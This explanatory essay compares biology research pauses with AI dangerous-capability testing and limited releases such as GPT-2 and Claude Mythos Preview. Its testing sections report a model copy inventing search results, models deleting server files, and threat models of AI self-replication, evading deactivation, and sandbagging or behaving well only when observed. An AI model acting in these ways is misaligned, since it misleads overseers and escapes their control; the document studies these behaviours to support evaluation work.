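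The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that research should proceed under strict guidelines. They kept a ban on some experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines in July 1976.

These guidelines required stricter precautions for more hazardous experiments. Physical containment ranged from P1, standard laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria. At the middle of its three levels, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded the vast majority of this research, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

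### Who broke ranks, and who went round the rules

Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, though many had protested against it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Commercial plans continued, however. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their methods. The application did not breach the moratorium, but Berg worried that publicity about it might derail the safety discussions. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

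The best-documented breach came in early 1977, when the guidelines were already in force. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, was trying to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria. He used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that he wrongly thought the NIH had cleared. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria and destroyed them only later. The university investigated after hearing rumours.

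The rules affected how competitors tried to make human insulin, a valuable product. Copying the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in one, so Genentech hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. Arthur Riggs, who led that work with Keiichi Itakura, later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech's bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978, ahead of university laboratories that had to cope with the rules.

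Riggs's testimony is unusually good evidence that naming a danger changed what another developer did. But Genentech found a route the rules had left open and did not slow down. Yi suggests the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. A restriction can therefore change who wins a race, and even reward the competitor that finds a way around it.

The moratorium delayed the experiments it named by at least seven months, and the guidelines delayed some of them for longer. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the moratorium slowed progress briefly, while a standard set of rules later helped the research move forward. Scientists soon found that the dangers were minimal. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, when the NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, it suggested shifting the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions.

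### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Critics feared that the virus might escape and that someone might use the published method to make a weapon. A US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details.

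On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily in mammals, and on experiments with the live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the organisers had partly modelled the pause on the recombinant DNA moratorium. Fouchier acknowledged that they were also worried about governments stopping the work. US government agencies that carried out or funded such research also agreed to observe the pause.

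In February a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting recommended continuing the pause until authorities had clarified the safety conditions for the work, and the researchers agreed. The pause lasted just over a year. It did not cover publication, and both studies appeared in full in May and June, after the advisory board reversed its recommendation in March. So for the second half of the pause, scientists who had not signed could read how to make such viruses.

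### What the bird flu pause stopped

In May 2013 researchers in Harbin, China, reported that they had made 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus. Five spread efficiently through the air between guinea pigs. The researchers said they had finished these experiments before the pause began, according to CIDRAP News' *Study: Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs* (2013). The pause had kept them from testing the hybrids in ferrets. If their account is right, the pause delayed the next step for a team other than the two that had started the controversy. But it came too late to stop the team from making the hybrids, and few outsiders would have known about them before the results were published.

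Restarting the research was awkward, as Alaga and Schuett later expected it would be for AI. In October 2012 Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had settled its rules. Forty scientists declared the voluntary pause over in January 2013, after which each laboratory's restart date depended on its government and funder. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that didn't depend on NIH money, while Kawaoka had to wait for new US funding rules, which came in February.

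Participants and critics disagreed about whether the pause had achieved anything besides delay. The scientists who ended it said it had given them time to explain their safety measures and governments time to review their policies. In CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because no independent party had weighed the risks against the benefits. Michael Osterholm, a member of the US advisory board, supported the research but said that, after a year, the question of how to share dangerous details safely was still unresolved.

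### The US funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014 US government laboratories reported a series of accidents. One lab had shipped live anthrax by mistake, and another had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. That October the government stopped funding research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, though agencies could exempt urgent work. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that the government also asked researchers with other funding to pause, but it could not make them. The NIH resumed funding in December 2017, after an outside contractor had completed the kind of risk-benefit analysis that Ebright had found missing.

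This pause lasted more than three years and clearly delayed some projects. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes two that had been due to go ahead until the pause froze them. They went to a new review in 2018 and won approval after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It is much harder to know whether the pause delayed the creation of a dangerous virus, because laboratories elsewhere, or with private money, could still have created one.

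Even for government-funded work, the rule depended on someone's judgement of what an experiment would produce. The NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant that supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. But it required the researchers to stop and report the result if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain, a condition much like an if-then commitment. The NIH has said the viruses in this project were too different genetically to have produced the virus that causes COVID-19.

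Epstein also doubts the review system that replaced the pause caught everything it should have. It considered only four proposals in seven years, but 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create such enhanced viruses. Those 63 may have misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant research may have escaped review. Scientists have continued to argue, and in May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States and in foreign laboratories with US support, as Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* recounts.

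### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so a child born from it can pass the change on. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier after 2012. The main danger was to the children and their descendants, since an edit could damage other genes or affect only some of a child's cells. Many people also objected to altering future generations at all.

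Scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s. The journal article *Trust in Science* describes the same sequence in both cases: informal discussions, a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then a larger conference. In December 2015 the American and Chinese academies of sciences, the US National Academy of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit on the question in Washington. Its organising committee declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. But the committee gave nobody the job of deciding when those conditions had been met, and it had no power to punish anyone who went ahead.

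In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV usually needs to enter cells. The announcement came just before a second international summit, in Hong Kong, whose organisers condemned the work as irresponsible. He had told several American scientists about his plans beforehand. Some had advised him not to go ahead, but none had warned the public.

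Chinese investigators concluded that He Jiankui had raised his own money and deliberately avoided oversight. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The case also involved a third child. After his release in 2022 he returned to research.

In 2019, in response to his announcement, a group of prominent scientists, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing, and the WHO set up a committee to develop standards for overseeing it. China also made implanting edited human embryos a crime in serious cases. A third international summit, held in London in 2023, declared that heritable editing remained unacceptable.

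The 2015 statement may have discouraged other scientists from trying to create gene-edited children sooner. But as in the earlier calculation with companies B, C and D, their restraint could delay the first births only until the outsider, He Jiankui, finished. His prison sentence and the new Chinese law may do more to delay later cases, because they give anyone tempted to follow him a personal reason to hesitate.

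### Why the first two agreements held

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bird flu, 2012–13 | Heritable editing, 2015–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small field, with its leaders among the signatories | 39 signatories, in a limited number of countries | Many laboratories and fertility clinics |
| Funders and journals | The NIH funded most of the work | The NIH funded both teams; journals held back their papers for months | He raised his own money and announced the births online |
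| Visibility of the work | Scientists discussed plans with colleagues | Known teams, but some results appeared long afterwards | He hid the work from the public |
| Commercial stakes | Growing quickly | Small | Small at first, with a possible future market |
| Agreement on the danger | Enough to defer two types of experiment | The signatories defended the work as safe | Wide agreement that it was too early |

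How widely biologists agreed on the danger explains little about which agreements held. Fouchier and Kawaoka thought their flu experiments were safe but paused them anyway, partly to avoid a government ban. Scientists agreed much more widely that heritable editing was premature, but their agreement to hold back from it failed. The flu researchers worked in a small field where colleagues, journals and funders could all make it hard for anyone to carry on. He Jiankui needed only a small team, some money and willing patients, and most of his colleagues learned what he had done only after the twins were born.

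The two successful agreements also required little sacrifice. They covered a narrow set of experiments, and signers could continue other research. The flu researchers expected to lose only 60 days. Nobody knows whether they would have agreed to the full year at the start, or whether Cohen and Boyer would have signed a letter that stopped all their work with recombinant DNA.

### Whether biology is a guide to AI

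Writers on AI have often cited these cases as encouragement. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments listed heritable gene editing and work on enhanced viruses among the technologies that society had paused. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) calls the Asilomar measures effective and cites a 2015 study by the AI researcher Katja Grace, who found several similarities with AI, including that people in both cases worried about a fairly new kind of risk from a new technology and had to reason about it in complicated ways.

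*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that regulating AI need not stop research. Scientists voluntarily halted their work, assessed the risks and agreed on precautions, and decades of productive research followed without a documented public health incident. This is a reasonable argument for careful rules, but the lack of incidents is weak evidence that the precautions prevented a disaster. If the dangers were minimal, there would probably have been few incidents without them. The example also supports supervised research more than a long delay, since the scientists at Asilomar chose to restart.

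The same paper takes its account of the safety record from an essay that Berg wrote in 2008. Berg also drew a less encouraging lesson there, that publicly funded scientists should work out the rules with the wider public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. He was not writing about AI, but by his reasoning AI would be a poor candidate for another Asilomar, since the frontier developers are companies. Yi's history supports Berg's view. Yi concludes that the moratorium failed to deal with the commercial motives already emerging, and by the late 1970s arguments about competition and patents had largely displaced the concern about safety.

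Participants in a shared AI pause would also have to give up more than the biologists did. The biologists gave up particular experiments, whereas a frontier developer would have to hold back the models its business depends on. On the other hand, training a frontier model takes far more money and equipment than editing an embryo, so there are fewer groups to persuade and their work is harder to hide.

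AI has no equivalent of the NIH, which could stop an American biologist's work by refusing to fund it. The nearest substitute may be cloud companies, which Alaga and Schuett wanted to involve in enforcing pauses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a similar proposal, in which cloud companies would also keep records and verify that developers follow the rules. But the NIH could read a description of an experiment before deciding whether to fund it, while a cloud company would first have to find out what its customers were training.

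## Testing models for self-replication and help with weapons

The biologists who signed the 1974 letter put off their experiments before anyone had shown them to be dangerous. Barnes's plan asks developers to stop once a test has found a danger, so its success depends largely on whether the finding would convince a developer who doubts it. Testers have looked in particular for self-replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without its developer's permission, and for the ability to help people with little training make biological weapons.

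### The first self-replication test

Barnes's group, then called ARC Evals and now METR, began with self-replication because many of the catastrophes it thought plausible depended on a model copying itself. A thief might steal a model's weights and run the model on rented servers. Or a model might work through its developer's service, using a small program that nobody would notice among millions of customers. Once copies had spread, they would be hard to stop.

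Barnes also expected models to be able to replicate themselves before they gained some of the more dangerous abilities. A model that can't make a small improvement to the program it runs in without breaking something is probably not about to redesign itself into something far more capable. So if a model clearly fails the replication test, that is also some evidence that it won't rapidly improve itself.

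A language model alone only produces text, so the testers wrote a small program, called scaffolding, that let the model run code on a server, reason to itself, and hand a task to a new copy of itself. Their method also included fine-tuning, or further training, to make the model better at using these tools. They then gave it parts of the larger job, such as improving its own scaffolding, writing a convincing scam message, or paying for a new server and starting a copy on it.

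In her 2023 talk, Barnes showed how text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's most capable public models at the time, handled the first of these. The model had to change the scaffolding so that it could see how much more text it had room to process. It sensibly gave the first step, finding the relevant lines of code, to a new copy of itself. The copy searched, found nothing and saved the blank result in a file. It then opened the file, reported that it had found matches and invented a summary of them, so the first copy continued with false information.

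Barnes didn't think fine-tuning alone would fix this. The model confused the server with the scaffolding and its own weights, lost track of long tasks, and quite often deleted all the files on its server. But it could divide a job into reasonable parts and identify the need to check its work. By 2023 Barnes could point to the step at which the model failed, whereas a few years earlier, she said, it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a model could replicate itself.

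Testers could estimate how far a model was from success by correcting its mistakes and letting it continue. A model that finishes the job after three corrections is close to success, while one that makes five new kinds of mistake after each correction is much further away.

The test leaves out some dangers. A model might know enough biology to help someone make a weapon but be very bad at running a server. Another might influence millions of users in conversation without being able to do anything else. Barnes acknowledged both gaps and said her group lacked the staff to fill them.

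### What a 60 percent success rate means

Newer models do much better than text-davinci-003. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. It ran these tests in controlled settings, whereas on the open internet a company renting out servers may check who its customer is or close an account with unusual activity.

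A success rate on separate tasks is also hard to convert into a chance of replication. Suppose that replication takes five steps and a model has a 60 percent chance of completing each. If a single failure ends the attempt, the model succeeds about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). If it can try each step three times, its chance of completing a step rises to about 94 percent and its chance of completing all five to about 72 percent. The five steps are invented, and the calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Still, the same test score can correspond to a low or high risk, depending on how many mistakes a model can make before somebody notices.

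A developer who wants to continue can therefore accept the score and still deny that it shows a danger. To rule out this reply, testers would have to let a model attempt the whole job in realistic conditions, but more realistic tests carry a greater risk of real harm.

### Would a positive result persuade sceptics?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute put almost exactly this question to 11 AI sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median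 concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. They also estimated what that chance would be if METR, or a similar group, found by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild".

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
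|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by the end of 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe, before knowing | 0.1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if testers report the finding | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.1% | 23% |

Rosenberg and colleagues present the sceptics' move from 0.1 to 1 percent as a tenfold increase and say that the sceptics would become "much more worried", though some people who cite this study treat the move as disappointingly small. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most people dying. So a sceptic who ran an AI company might well change its plans after such a finding, even while thinking that catastrophe was unlikely. However, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about beliefs and did not require anyone to say what they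 would give up.

The sceptics could have raised their estimates further without contradicting themselves. Someone who gives the finding a 1 percent chance and catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can put the chance of catastrophe as high as 10 percent if the finding is made (0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1). The median sceptic put it at 1 percent. Only one sceptic doubted that the abilities were very likely to be dangerous. That sceptic pointed out that a model might barely have the abilities, that it might not use them to hurt people, and that the news would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

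The concerned group reacted less predictably. Some members would become more worried because they would expect dangerous AI sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem by 2030. A positive finding would have widened the disagreement between the researchers' median pair of participants from about 23 percentage points to 30, because the concerned participant would have moved much further than the sceptic. The researchers expected the question to bring the groups slightly closer mainly because the concerned group would become a little less worried if 2030 passed without such a finding.

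The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that sceptics were typically unpersuaded by theoretical arguments but would respond to real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. This supports Barnes's decision to build concrete tests. But the most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics cared most about other superforecasters, and the views of well-known AI safety researchers would not have moved the median sceptic at all. A tester with a worrying result may therefore have to convince a few respected sceptics before the rest take notice.

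The definition of self-replication also matters. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study was confused by its criteria. One seemed to require only that surviving copies start new ones when somebody deactivates a copy. Another described a system that could break into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Given the UK results, the sceptics' 1 percent now looks low if the easier criterion is enough, but perhaps not if the harder one applies.

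### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Help with biological weapons is harder to demonstrate, because researchers can't responsibly let people try to make one. They have to test whether a model helps people with harmless work that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

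The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, then worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous questions.

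The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they imitated how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference far too small to draw conclusions from. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also got further through the procedures. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21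 were completed by more people in the AI group than in the internet group.

The trial was too small for such difficult work. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the main result doesn't show whether a model gives no help or quite a lot.

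After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, which suggests that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate by these figures gives a rate with AI of about 9 percent, though anything from 5 to 15 percent is compatible with the data.

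The trial can't show whether a model reaches the 10 percent chance of success in Karnofsky's example of a capability threshold. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a harmless target, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project, so their job was easier than a real attacker's. But they had at most 156 hours, while the attacker in Karnofsky's example has six months.

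The trial showed that high scores on written tests are a poor guide to how much a model helps in practice. Models were beating experts on biology questions, yet both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The AI group's belief that the models were helping them declined between the second week and the eighth.

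Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, because models and people's skill in using them will both improve. The models in the trial are now more than a year old. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the researchers say no funder had authority over the trial's design.

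### Precaution and the grey zone

By the time the trial began, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, one of the models the participants used, with the stronger safeguards it adopted in May 2025. OpenAI took similar precautions in July for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could.

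These classifications are precautionary, meaning that developers treat a model as though it had crossed a capability threshold because they can't rule it out. This is a sensible way for a company to handle uncertainty, since unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a catastrophe. But it gives rivals little reason to stop. In both cases the company released its product with extra protection, so rivals also saw that the classification need not delay a release.

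A developer needs much weaker evidence to take precautions itself than to make others stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company adds safeguards when it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model gives serious help to terrorists, while its rival would hold back only at 50 percent. If the evidence leads both to put the chance at 20 percent, the careful company acts and the rival carries on, even though they agree about the evidence. This is Karnofsky's grey zone, and it lasts as long as the evidence stays between those two levels.

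In February 2026, Karnofsky described Anthropic's months in the grey zone and mentioned a randomised trial whose results were still to come. Hong and colleagues had published the results of their trial a few days earlier, so he may have meant a different one. Their results would not have settled the matter in any case, because a company could cite the 5.2 and 6.6 percent as a reason to continue, or cite the trial's failure to rule out a doubling of a novice's chances as a reason to be careful.

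Research like this is also slow. The trial finished in August 2025, and its results were published the following February. Participants gained access to two newer models before the eight weeks were over. If developers release new models every few months, the results of a trial this thorough will usually be about a model that has already been replaced. They could still support a law or an agreement about later models, but they would come too late to serve as a warning about the one tested.

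Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risks, but late enough that campaigners could realistically win global action. Coordinated pausing relies on something like that line. An agreement could instead require every developer to stop whenever one of them cannot show that its model is safe. That would settle the unclear cases, but it would also halt many harmless models, and a company that doubts the danger would have little reason to sign.

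### What a negative result takes for granted

When a model fails a dangerous task, the tester has to assume that nobody else could have got it to perform better. Barnes's group used scaffolding and planned to use fine-tuning for this reason. But people keep inventing better tools after the test. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since their trial make fewer errors with DNA sequences, which the models their participants used handled badly. A negative result may therefore become outdated even if the model's weights haven't changed.

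The tester also has to know why the model failed. The models that Barnes tested in 2023 tried to replicate but were not good enough, and she regarded this as the only reason to feel safe. She expected that later models might be able to do dangerous things but decline to. In that case the tester has to show that the model would decline in every situation it is likely to meet, including ones that nobody thought to test. The tester also has to rule out that the model behaves well only while it seems to be under observation.

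Barnes suggested fine-tuning as a partial answer to models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly. If testers train a model to succeed at a task, each round of training should improve its performance, even if it started out deliberately doing badly. Barnes thought a model would have to be extraordinarily capable to resist this. She also suggested testing versions of a model saved at short intervals during its training, so that testers could investigate an ability that suddenly disappeared.

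Fine-tuning works best when testers can repeat a task thousands of times and score it automatically, as they can with much computer work but not with months of laboratory experiments. Fine-tuning also helps little with a model that behaves well only during tests, because that model has already shown that it can do what the testers ask. An outside tester normally needs the developer's permission to fine-tune a model, so an uncooperative developer can make a negative result much less informative by refusing.

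### How late a warning may be

Even when testing works, testers may take some time to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. It places all dangerous capabilities on a single scale, y, from least to most severe. An AI system's true level at time t is yₜ. Testers don't know this number, so they estimate it as ŷ, the highest level at which any of their tests detects a danger.

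How good the estimate is depends on the tests' sensitivity, r(y), which is the rate at which they detect that a system has reached level y. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level x, below the true one, is

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ₓ^yₜ r(u) du).

If the sensitivity is the same at every level, this becomes simpler. When a system has passed a threshold by g units, the chance that the tests have detected it is 1 − e^(−rg). The following figures use two invented sensitivities:

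| Units past the threshold | Chance of detection, r = 0.1 | Chance of detection, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 39% | 22% |
| 10 | 63% | 39% |
| 20 | 86% | 63% |

With the better tests, the chance of detection reaches one half when the system is about 7 units past the threshold, and the average estimate is about 10 units too low. With the worse tests, these figures are about 14 and 20 units. If testers have no tests for the first 10 units above the threshold, a system can move through that range without any chance of setting off a warning.

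This lag reduces how long a warning can delay other developers. Suppose company A's model crosses the threshold six months before company B is due to finish its own dangerous system, and A's models improve by one unit a month. Testers have a 45 percent chance of catching A's model before B finishes if they use the better tests, and a 26 percent chance if they use the worse ones. Otherwise, the warning comes too late to stop B from finishing, even if B would have kept a promise to pause.

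Bova and colleagues assume that tests for levels above a system's true one always come back negative, so their testers miss dangers but never raise false alarms. This leaves out disputes over whether a positive result is real, which may cause further delay. Their single scale is also a simplification, because one number couldn't describe a result like that of Hong's trial, in which AI seemed to help people grow cells but not assemble DNA.

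They name uncertainty about how fast capabilities will advance and competition between frontier developers as the two main causes of late or mistaken warnings. Either can keep testers from building up the resources they need, or stop the people in charge from acting on a good estimate. They advise dividing new investment between tests close to the estimated frontier, which keep the estimate up to date, and tests for much more severe dangers. If capabilities then jump further than expected, a test for those more severe dangers already exists, which limits how far a system can advance before someone notices.

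## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that finds a danger in its own model can restrict access without waiting for other developers to agree. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote passable English. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Both companies described the risk publicly, but neither had an agreement with its rivals about what should happen next.

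Limiting a release might keep outsiders from using the withheld model, or one as capable, for a while. It might also slow other developers' efforts to build a similar model. Barnes hoped for a delay in building, but a delay in access can still be useful if people spend the time preparing.

### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could continue the text for a page or more. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that about half of these continuations were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit.

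OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. These harms fall far short of a catastrophe, so GPT-2 was not a dangerous system in the sense used here. It also had not crossed any capability threshold set by OpenAI.

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, and released a much smaller version. But it published a technical paper and described GPT-2 as a direct enlargement of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and trained on more than ten times the data. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the implications.

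*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers. Some said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

In May OpenAI changed its approach to a "staged release", as MIT Technology Review reported, and began to publish larger versions one at a time. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the dates:

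| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave four research institutions access to the larger versions so that they could study them.

### Two student copies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own full-size version of GPT-2, mostly in April and May 2019. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that it had taken about 200 hours of work and €600–800 of his own money. A Google research programme gave him the computing power for the main training run, which lasted about a week. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he decided not to publish it.

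Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their copy of GPT-2 in August. They had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the value of the computing at about $50,000. They too thanked Google for providing it. Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the collections they tried.

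Google's part in both copies of GPT-2 is a reason to doubt that cloud companies would enforce a pause. Google gave Leahy the equipment without a rigorous application, and neither student team describes Google asking whether GPT-2 should be copied.

Leahy's decision is an unusually clear example of counterfactual delay because he had announced a release date and changed his plan after hearing arguments. If he would otherwise have published on 1 July, his restraint kept a full-size model from the public for one to two months. The Brown students then ended the delay by publishing their own model, like company D in the earlier calculation.

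OpenAI's own decision to withhold GPT-2 delayed public access by about six months. AI researchers normally shared their models, so OpenAI would probably have published GPT-2 in February if it had not been worried about misuse. The first full-size copy came out in August. This estimate is firmer than most because the model already existed in February, so we don't have to guess how long it would have taken to build.

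Withholding GPT-2 did not stop other developers from building similar models. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By then the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was still holding back. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give others a complete example of a staged release.

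### What OpenAI said it had learned

Looking back in August, OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had some evidence for this. Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for language models, had decided not to release a large model of its own. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had held back the larger versions of GROVER, which could write and detect fake news. The start-up AI21 had published only a small version of its text generator.

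These groups limited what they released, but they still built their models, and their caution didn't stop others. The two Brown students made their copy of GPT-2 by adapting code from GROVER, whose developers had followed OpenAI's example in limiting release.

Before the announcement, OpenAI also did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. Solaiman and colleagues later reported that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". This information mattered because the effect of one developer's decision often depends on what the others decide. The Brown students had likewise tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions and failed. OpenAI recommended better communication between organisations, which became a central part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme four years later.

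By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. One research partner had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But in another partner's survey, the full model's writing scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish the full model.

The lack of misuse doesn't show whether withholding GPT-2 prevented any. Perhaps the model was less useful to spammers than OpenAI had feared. OpenAI acknowledged that skilled groups might have escaped its notice, and that motivated ones could build their own models. Jack Clark, who had helped write the original announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, reflected on the episode in 2024. He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies, but still thought governments should monitor AI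 more systematically (Willison, 2024).

Staged release also depends on keeping the larger model secure. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the general-purpose model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a restricted preview for organisations that protect important software. Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than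 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a "head start". The model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, and the partners could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class safely.

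Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic was limiting a tool that could do serious damage if misused, particularly in attacks on systems that many people depend on. Anthropic also published far more about its model than OpenAI had, in a 244-page model card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that the company had never before published a model card without offering the model for sale.

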